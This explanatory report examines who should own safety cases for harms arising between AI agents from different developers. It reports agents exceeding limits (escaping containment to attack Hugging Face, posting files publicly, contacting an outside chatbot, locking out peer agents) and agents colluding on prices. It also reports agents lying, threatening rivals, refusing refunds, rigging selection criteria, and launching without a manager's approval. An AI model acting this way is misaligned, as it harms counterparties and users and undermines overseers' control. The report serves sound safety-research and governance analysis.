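# Who owns the safety case for harms between AI systems from different developers

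## What a safety case is and why harm between agents falls outside it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as ordering supplies, negotiating a contract, trading shares, or monitoring a network for intruders. As firms and individuals use more agents, the agents increasingly deal with one another, and they may well run on models from different companies. These interactions can cause harm even when each agent works as its developer intended. *Interaction harm* is harm that comes from how two or more agents act on one another and that may not appear in tests of each agent alone.

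In nuclear power, rail and some other dangerous industries, a company must explain in writing why its installation is safe before operating it. This document is called a safety case, and several researchers, governments and AI companies are interested in using it for advanced AI. For a single system, it is obvious who should write the safety case. But an interaction between two agents involves at least two *developers* (the companies that train the models or build the agents), two *deployers* (the people or organisations that put the agents to work for their own purposes) and perhaps a regulator. It is unclear which of them has to argue that the interaction will be safe.

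### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition follows *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, the setting and the conditions under which the argument holds. The claim, which the paper calls the objective, states what "safe enough" means. The argument explains why the claim follows from the evidence, and the evidence consists of test results, expert judgements and other observable facts.

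Their worked sketch concerns a hypothetical model that anyone with a free online account can use. Its scope covers how the developer trained the model, who can access it, and a margin for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools. If the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch claims that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million, on the grounds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. As evidence, the developer offers its own capability tests, consultations with experts on where the danger thresholds lie, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. Throughout, the system is presumed unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe, so a gap in the argument counts against the system.

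Safety cases were first developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Regulators in these industries used to set design rules, and companies met their obligations by following them. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases made companies responsible for doing so, and the method has since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Critics warn that a weak case that nobody can review properly gives false comfort.

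For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, the same authors place the burden on the developer, who writes the case for an independent party to review and a board of directors or a regulator to decide on. They argue that developers know more about their systems than any regulator does, that fixed rules would soon go out of date, and that the few companies at the frontier can bear the cost. Many of these companies can already build on a safety framework, a company-wide plan for managing risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 that published or updated one in 2025.

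A safety case works best when the developer can say where its system ends. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say an organisation has to define system boundaries and operating conditions, among other things, at the outset. AI makes both hard to define. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases rely on clear boundaries and known ways of failing, whereas the owner of an AI application often depends on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. An agent's counterpart in a negotiation is even harder to account for, because the developer has no contract with the counterpart's maker and may not know which model it runs on. Other companies' agents can therefore enter a safety case only as an *operating assumption*,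 a statement about the outside world that the case relies on but does not prove.

A second difficulty with the developer writing the safety case is that it may never have seen the finished agent, let alone the other agents that agent will deal with. Buhl and colleagues use "developer" to mean the organisation that trains the complete frontier model, not the companies that build products on top of it. An agent that negotiates freight rates, for example, may consist of a frontier model plus the instructions, tools and spending limits that a smaller firm added.

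### Arguing, paying and repairing

People often confuse three duties that can fall on different parties. *Ownership* of a safety case is the duty to make the argument before the system runs, keep it current and answer for it if it proves wrong. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. *Repair* is the duty to fix the fault so the harm does not recur.

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's agent fail to agree on an order, and the shops run out of stock. The retailer may owe its franchisees compensation, and perhaps only the company that trained the model can correct how it bargains. Both could act promptly after the failure, but nobody would have been required to check, before the agents met, whether they could be trusted to reach a deal.

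The duties affect one another. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could read a safety case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that legal liability often depends on what a party should reasonably have expected, and that perhaps neither developer nor user is liable if neither should have expected the harm. If so, a missing safety case can matter both before and after an accident, because nobody looks for the danger beforehand and there is no record afterwards of what anyone should have foreseen. An *accountability gap* is a harm for which no party had to argue safety in advance, or for which nobody can be held responsible afterwards.

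### Two tested agents and no deal

Two agents might have to divide 100 dollars or 100 hours of computing time. Each demands a share. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the deal fails and both get nothing.

Each developer has trained and tested its agent against a practice partner that accepts 40 out of 100 but no less. The best demand against that partner is 60, because 61 would be rejected and 50 would leave 10 unclaimed. Both agents learn to demand 60, and both close a deal in every test. When the two agents meet, their demands total 120, so there is no deal and both get nothing.

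Neither developer's tests could have shown this. The results were accurate, and either agent would still do well with a partner that asks for 40. A more realistic practice partner would help, but it would not be enough. Suppose some of the agents in circulation ask for 40 and the rest ask for 60. An agent that asks for 40 always gets 40. An agent that asks for 60 gets 60 when its partner asks for 40 and nothing otherwise, so it does better on average only if more than two thirds of its partners ask for 40. The best design for one developer depends on what all the others have released, and it can change with their next release. A situation in which each agent's best action depends on what the others do is called a *strategic interaction*.

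Real agents can exchange offers and back down, so they may still reach a deal after both open by demanding 60. But incompatible demands also occur in this kind of bargaining. An agent that does not know how badly the other side needs a deal has to weigh a higher demand against the risk of refusal, and sometimes both sides demand too much. Because the failure comes from incentives and private information, Hammond and colleagues do not expect more capable models to remove it by default.

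The obvious remedy is to test the agents together, but this would take thousands of tests a year. Twenty developers make 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. If each developer releases twelve versions a year, each pair has 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of versions, for a total of 190 × 144 = 27,360, or about 75 a day. If each old version is retired as soon as its successor is released, each of the year's 240 releases needs testing against only the other developers' 19 current versions, which makes 4,560 tests. If old versions stay in use, testing agents in groups of three raises the total to nearly two million combinations.

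Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to joint testing, since a short automated negotiation takes little of it. But each pair of models would need testing under many different instructions, tools and spending limits, and this would have to happen before release, when companies least want to show a model to a competitor. Hammond and colleagues name commercial sensitivity as a barrier to joint testing and suggest that governments could broker it, for instance through their AI safety institutes. Even a clean result would prove less than it once did, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

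Developers have hardly begun to test for harm between agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that companies build and test AI systems in isolation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson looked at the system cards that companies publish with their models and found only two exceptions: a few basic tests by Anthropic and one simulated business contest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that evaluations of single agents cannot predict what happens between agents.

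### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures between agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, the agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. In *conflict*, their goals differ but overlap, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In *collusion*, the agents cooperate when people do not want them to, typically harming a third party.

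Their example of miscoordination is a small driving experiment. They trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes (5%) before this training and in 31 of 40 (77.5%) after it. Each convention is safe on a road where everyone follows it. The models are now several generations old, and the researchers expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to do so.

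Negotiation breakdown counts as conflict because, as in the division of 100, both agents would have preferred almost any agreement to nothing. Escalation usually counts too, since each side responds to the other's last move until they reach an outcome neither wanted. Mutual exploitation is also conflict. Agents take from one another, or from a resource they share, until all are worse off. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of agents had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 language models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. If two agents stop exploiting each other and work together against a third party, as when two sellers act against their customers, the failure becomes collusion.

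The distinction between miscoordination, conflict and collusion affects what a safety case would have to contain. A shared convention can fix miscoordination, and someone with authority can set one. Conflict is harder to fix, because an agent that serves its owner faithfully may be more willing to fight for its owner's share. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent disaster between the agents. The agents and their owners may all profit from collusion, so none of them has much reason to look for it or report it.

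All three kinds of failure can also occur among agents from a single company. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study by Anthropic found all three among agents built on its own Claude models. But a company that makes all the agents can at least test and change them together.

### Agents that accept correction alone and resist it as a group

Safety cases for AI may come to rely on the claim that a human can stop the system. An agent is called *corrigible* if it lets people check it, change it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that two agents can each be corrigible on their own but not as a pair.

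They start from a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). An agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It does not know how much the action is worth to the human, only a range of likely values. Waiting helps because the human will usually block a harmful action, but the human sometimes makes mistakes. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative. When its estimate of the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent waits exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. It therefore defers when it is unsure enough of the action's value and considers the human reliable enough.

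Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. A firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent, and one manager who can stop both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first campaign would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. With σ and β both set to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent prefers to wait if the other is off. The table gives the profit that agent 1 expects, then the profit that agent 2 expects.

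| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching without permission (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Both campaigns launch without the manager's approval, and this is the only outcome in which neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. An agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Both agents are trying to increase the firm's profit and differ only in their estimates of it, so the result doesn't depend on selfishness.

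If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, any number of corrigible agents will form a corrigible group. But small departures from that sum are enough to break this result. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits, because the threshold is 0.5. If the two actions together bring a fixed bonus of 0.15 and the other agent acts, the first agent now expects to add 0.55 and stops waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report the same breakdown under many other ways of combining the two values.

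This is a proof about a simplified model, so it does not show how often real agents behave this way. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot talk to each other and answer to a single human. Agents from different developers will normally answer to different humans, which Agrawal and colleagues expect to make matters worse. An earlier version of their paper comes closer to that situation by describing two nations that each run a cyber-defence agent. In its illustrative payoffs, each side gets 6 if both agents wait for their humans and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waited gets 2. Each agent therefore does best by matching the other's choice. A developer could truthfully show that its agent defers to humans when alone. Whether the agent still defers in a crisis would depend on how it expects the other agent to act, and the developer has never examined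 that other agent.

### Who could own the argument

Candidates to own a safety case for interactions between agents from different developers include the developer, the deployer and a regulator. The developer knows its own agent best and can retrain it, but knows little about other developers' agents. The deployer decides where the agent goes, whom it deals with and how much it may spend. It notices when deals fail, but usually has little idea why. A regulator could demand information from both sides and impose a common convention, but it has less expertise than the companies and no power outside its jurisdiction. If it wrote the safety case itself, someone else would have to review it.

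The remaining option is for all the parties to own the safety case together, with each stating what it guarantees and what it assumes the others guarantee (an *assume-guarantee argument*). The danger is that everyone relies on a guarantee that nobody has given. Hammond and colleagues expect private actors to do too little about such risks if left to themselves, because each bears the burden of precautions that mostly benefit others. An *environment operator*, which runs the marketplace, exchange or payment network where agents meet, can take on part of the work under any of the four arrangements.

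Three questions help to choose between the candidates in a particular case: who could see the danger, who could act on it, and who could be held accountable. The answers can differ even in the division of 100. Neither developer could see the danger from its own tests, but a marketplace that hosted both agents would notice it after a few failed deals. Either developer could act by lowering its agent's demand to 40, but the other side would then get 60 every time. On accountability, each developer can show a clean test record, and no one was required to vouch for the two agents together.

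## Model developers: OpenAI's safety cases, the EU code and Anthropic's tests

Developers have done more in practice than the other possible owners of a safety case. In 2026 OpenAI published rules for the safety cases it writes about its own models, and Anthropic published experiments on how its agents treat one another. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to justify releasing them. Each of these efforts starts with one company's own models, and it is less clear how far any of them covers agents that another company built.

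### The incident behind OpenAI's rules

OpenAI tightened its rules after a serious accident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped their contained environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full danger, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In an August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for stronger safeguards, the incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability on the company's own risk scale.

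Several agents took part and influenced one another. Anderson, drawing on a talk by OpenAI's researchers, reports that agents meant to work separately left each other messages and shared methods. Some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so. OpenAI believes this was partly because it had trained agents to work as subordinates of other agents, which made them quick to defer. It is unclear how much the group worsened each agent's behaviour, since Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

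OpenAI later disclosed further cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which agents working together put a file on public hosting sites for other agents to fetch, although their instructions allowed only local files.

In all these cases the agents belonged to OpenAI, so the company could read their reasoning and retrain them afterwards. It could do neither with another company's agents.

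### What OpenAI's safety cases cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out the first rules on 28 September 2026. They concern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any such frontier training run. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it harder to argue rigorously about AI than about aircraft or nuclear power.

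*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out what the documentation has to cover. The training team must reduce the risk that training rewards cheating, and check whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them. It must also secure the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs, and keep attacking it to find weaknesses. Monitoring has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run stops automatically. OpenAI has to be ready to pause every run that relies on the argument if someone finds a new flaw that could undermine it.

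On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the account from training to public release. OpenAI divides this path into three stages and relies on different safeguards in each, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environment, cut off from the internet | Containment and monitoring |
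| Staff use | Employees' daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' own work and systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developer intends. A classifier is a program that judges requests or actions so that the company can block dangerous ones. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

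As 卜 and 日本時事新聞 describe these schemes, other companies appear mainly as victims to notify, testers to invite and customers to protect. An outside AI system appears only once, in an incident on 20 September when an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that the company stopped the task two and a half hours after staff began investigating. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

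OpenAI treated the contact itself as the failure. That makes sense in research, where the simplest argument that an agent is safe around outsiders is that it has no contact with them. The argument no longer works after release, because customers use agents partly to deal with outsiders.

At the release stage, OpenAI runs more alignment tests, uses automated attacks to check the model's defences, and publishes the results in a system card. Outside testers examine the most capable models. After release, the company searches across accounts for hacking, work on biological weapons, attempts to copy its models, and misbehaviour by the models. Such a search could in principle reveal that OpenAI's agents often fail to reach deals with a particular rival's agents. But failed negotiations are not among the things OpenAI searches for, and each customer might see only a few of them.

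Even a failure that someone notices might take a long time to become public. OpenAI promises to report simple incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties will generally follow a slower schedule. A clash between OpenAI's agent and another company's would probably be one of these complex cases.

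### Who checks the argument

As 卜 describes OpenAI's procedure, the leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. Another employee writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

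OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can also review the decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the committee can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay.

Some former insiders doubt that this is enough. In October 2026, three dismissed safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that safety staff need to disagree openly and work closely with outside experts, and that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to do so. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October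 2026), the Associated Press reported that OpenAI said the three broke its policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

OpenAI has since arranged for more outsiders to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

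Critics have focused on how much access these assessors get. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many researchers said the programme falls far short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outsiders the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors. Better access to OpenAI, however, would not let an assessor see how OpenAI's agents behave with Google's.

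The same limit applies to the audits that AI companies have promised the White House. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Each audit covers one company, so all six could find no problems and still miss a harm between two companies' agents, as both developers' tests did in the division of 100 dollars. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could still require joint tests.

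### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce that risk. They can comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. The Act's requirements for these models took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

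The code's chapter on safety and security requires something close to a safety case. Before releasing a model, a developer has to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report describes the model's abilities and tendencies, its expected uses, and how the developer assessed and reduced the risks. It must also state foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the developer later has reason to believe the justification has failed, it has to update the report.

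An appendix to the EU code lists sources of systemic risk, including a model's tendency to collude with other AI models or systems, miscoordinate with them or come into conflict with them. These are the three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues distinguish. The code also lists interactions with other AI systems among the wider circumstances that can add to the risk. A developer who signed the code therefore cannot dismiss harm between agents as someone else's concern.

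However, the code treats collusion and conflict as possible causes of a systemic risk and does not require a separate argument about them for every model. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but a developer that concludes that collusion between its agent and others would not cause harm on a systemic scale does not have to analyse it further.

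OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the code, is organised around the same four risks. OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable risk of severe harm, for example a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses in a single incident. Ten thousand failed supply deals costing $50,000 each would not fit this example, because the losses would total $500 million and would not come from a single incident. A crash caused by trading agents might qualify as a systemic risk.

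The loss-of-control category comes closest to covering conduct between agents. It includes actions that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, so it would cover an agent that extorted money from a rival's agent. The list does not include price-fixing or blocking another agent's legitimate work. OpenAI's three severity levels for this category describe how capable, independent and deceptive a single model is, but not how it behaves in a group.

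The duty to state when a justification would fail could be more useful here. A developer could write that its argument holds only while most agents its model deals with follow a common rule, such as keeping to agreed prices. The AI Office could then ask about this assumption about other companies' agents, and the developer would know what to watch for after release.

### What Anthropic's agents did to one another

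Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides some of the most detailed public evidence about agents in groups. In one of the experiments published on 13 August, three copies of the same Claude model worked on one codebase. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each had enough control over the shared machine to shut the others out. Anthropic based the setup on behaviour it had seen in real use, let each group run for four hours, and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

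Every model soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage one another. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. In an ending by force, one agent locked the others out. In an ending by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all the agents agreed to stop or agreed on a way to settle the matter. The remaining runs never settled.

With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all. In many of the successful runs, agents apologised, undid what they had done to the others and asked for a human to step in.

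The truces look less reassuring because Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster. If the program had been a hospital's booking system, the lockout might have done more damage than the truce could undo. Anyone relying on the 98% figure in a safety case would have to explain why the harm done before the truce was acceptable.

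A truce between agents can still leave some users worse off. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

Anthropic also put between three and eight agents into a pricing game. The agents all sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profit. In the standard version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards 10.

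A small example shows why sellers might avoid undercutting each other. Suppose that 100 buyers each want one item, and four sellers all charge 15 for an item that costs them 10. Each seller gets 25 buyers and earns 125 per round. A seller who cuts the price to 14.99 gets all 100 buyers and earns 499, a gain of 374. If the others then sell at cost, it earns nothing and gives up 125 per round, so by the third round of the price war it has lost more than it gained. A patient seller therefore has a reason to keep prices high as long as it expects the others to do the same.

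When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public price list. A rule against private messages would therefore not have prevented the collusion. Pricing algorithms in real markets have raised similar concerns.

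In a third experiment, the agents' goals conflicted only over a shared shortage. They had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent may get more done by asking more often, but when all of them do it, hardly anything gets through. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, though whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and how readily the model cooperates.

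Tests of a single agent could also overstate what a group can do. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. Each agent had only some of the facts, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups of other Claude models did so in 17 to 36%.

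Claude behaved worse in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest built by Andon Labs in which agents run rival vending-machine businesses. According to Anderson, Anthropic found that Claude often lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

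An agent that trusts everyone is easy to exploit, so Anthropic tried to protect Claude from other agents. This appears to have made Claude more dangerous to them. It is unclear whether Anthropic can remove the bad behaviour without making Claude easier to cheat.

### Arguing from one side of the interaction

These results are a strong reason for the developer to own at least part of the safety case. In the codebase experiment, the instructions and machines stayed the same, but the outcomes differed greatly between models. Deployers can choose a model, but only the developer can retrain it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. The developer also has evidence that outsiders usually lack. For example, Anthropic knows why the Rust agent proposed its criteria because it could read the agent's reasoning, while the other agents saw only a proposal that looked reasonable.

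But all the agents in Anthropic's experiments were Claude models. A truce requires everyone to agree, and in each run an agent met copies of itself that were equally inclined to make peace. Suppose Mythos 5 shared the machine with another company's agent that never backed down. If Mythos 5 stood down, the other agent would win and its user would get what they wanted; otherwise, the fight would continue. A developer whose agents often lost this way would have a commercial reason to make them more aggressive.

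Mixing agents from different developers might also reduce some harms, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time independently picked the same name for their version of a project. Agents from different companies might be less likely to flood a queue at the same moment, or find it harder to match prices without talking. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests, partly because they will not all be Claude. Its results therefore show that these failures can happen, but are weak evidence of how common they will be between companies.

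A developer can buy access to many rivals' released models and test against them, but it cannot do this with unreleased models. The number of pairs to test also grows quickly.

A model developer may not know enough about its customers to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, but a developer sells the same model for use in many. An agent that books meeting rooms and one that controls a company's servers may run on the same model, but only the second can lock other agents out of a server. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This would leave a gap where two companies' agents meet, since neither company controls the whole interaction.

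A developer could reply that it does not need to know every counterpart because its agent behaves acceptably with any of them. Drivers face a similar demand, since they must drive safely among people they have never practised with.

This reply works better for promises about an agent's conduct than for promises about outcomes. In the division of 100 dollars, an agent could guarantee a deal with every possible counterpart only by demanding nothing, so no sensible developer would promise a deal every time. But a developer could promise that its agent will never lock another agent out without permission, or that it will ask a human when its instructions conflict with another agent's. Whether the agent keeps such a promise depends on its own behaviour, even if the other agent makes the promise harder to keep.

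One of Anthropic's experiments shows how a developer might test such a promise without access to rivals' models. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a rate Anthropic set. At higher rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. A developer could also vary how stubborn, aggressive or willing to share the scripted agents are, and find the point at which its own agent's conduct breaks down.

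Such a test would need a wide range of counterparts, including hostile, confused and badly designed ones. Some would have to be new to the agent. Otherwise the developer might repeat the mistake of the two agents that learned to demand 60 from a predictable practice partner. Someone should also search for the counterpart that brings out the agent's worst behaviour, preferably someone whose employer does not profit from a clean result. The test would also need to give the agent realistic tools and permissions, since an agent that cannot lock others out will pass a test of whether it does.

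Testing would also take many runs. If an agent behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, the developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 120 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 meetings would take about 3,000 clean runs. Doing this for 20 kinds of counterpart would take 60,000 runs, or 240,000 hours of simulated work if each run lasts as long as Anthropic's codebase test. A developer could run many at once and shorten most of them, so a frontier company may be able to afford them.

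The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. That may be wrong for copies of one model, which could mostly fail at the same time even if their average failure rate is low. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could push many agents into the same misbehaviour at once. He argues that a safety case would fail if it relied only on evidence that models do not pursue a consistent hidden goal across different settings.

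Even if a test showed that Anthropic's agents stop fighting and ask for help, Anthropic could not decide which of the three languages the program in the codebase experiment should use, or whether three agents with conflicting instructions should have had that much control over one machine. In a real company, those choices would belong to the people who deployed the agents.

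## Deployers: agents that buy, sell and negotiate for different owners

If an agent overpays for a car or promises one tablet to two buyers, its owner seems the natural party to answer for it. As the deployer, the owner decides what the agent may trade and how much it may spend, and can withdraw it at any time. The developer usually knows none of this. Researchers have run several experiments with trading agents that work for different owners, and some of these experiments used models from different companies. Together they give a fair test of whether deployers could own the safety case.

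### Bargaining between models from different companies

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen family bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers told the buyer never to exceed its budget and the seller never to go below cost. Each pairing bargained over 50 products at five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

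Some agents broke these simple rules. Buyers went over budget at rates from 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B), only when the budget was below the retail price. Sellers went below cost at rates from 0.31% (o4-mini) to 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B). The best bargainer overall, o3, went over budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. A deployer who chose a model by the prices it obtained would have missed these violations.

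Some other negotiations ran out of rounds because the buyer kept pressing for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price. Zhu and colleagues saw this mostly in weaker models with low budgets. In the lowest-budget condition, the buyer could not cover the seller's cost, so the right move was to walk away.

These models are old, and later ones seem to close nearly all their deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply contracts, reports agreement in 99.4% of the negotiations that the seller opened. But the agents needed about three rounds on average, twice as many as an ideally rational pair, and delay was costly in this setting. They captured 96% of the available value before the cost of delay. After that cost, they captured 66%, compared with 93% for the rational pair. A test that only checks whether agents reach a deal would miss most of that loss.

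The owner of a weaker model also gets worse prices. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weaker models paid 1 to 2% more as buyers and received 7 to 14% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did when it traded with itself. The average price was about $1.4 million, so houses must dominate these figures. A 14% loss at that price is about $200,000.

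The seller's model affected the price far more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A buyer's owner can choose only the buyer's model, which has less effect on the price.

### Owners who did not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of a weaker model on real people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without checking back with the employees. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Opus 4.5.

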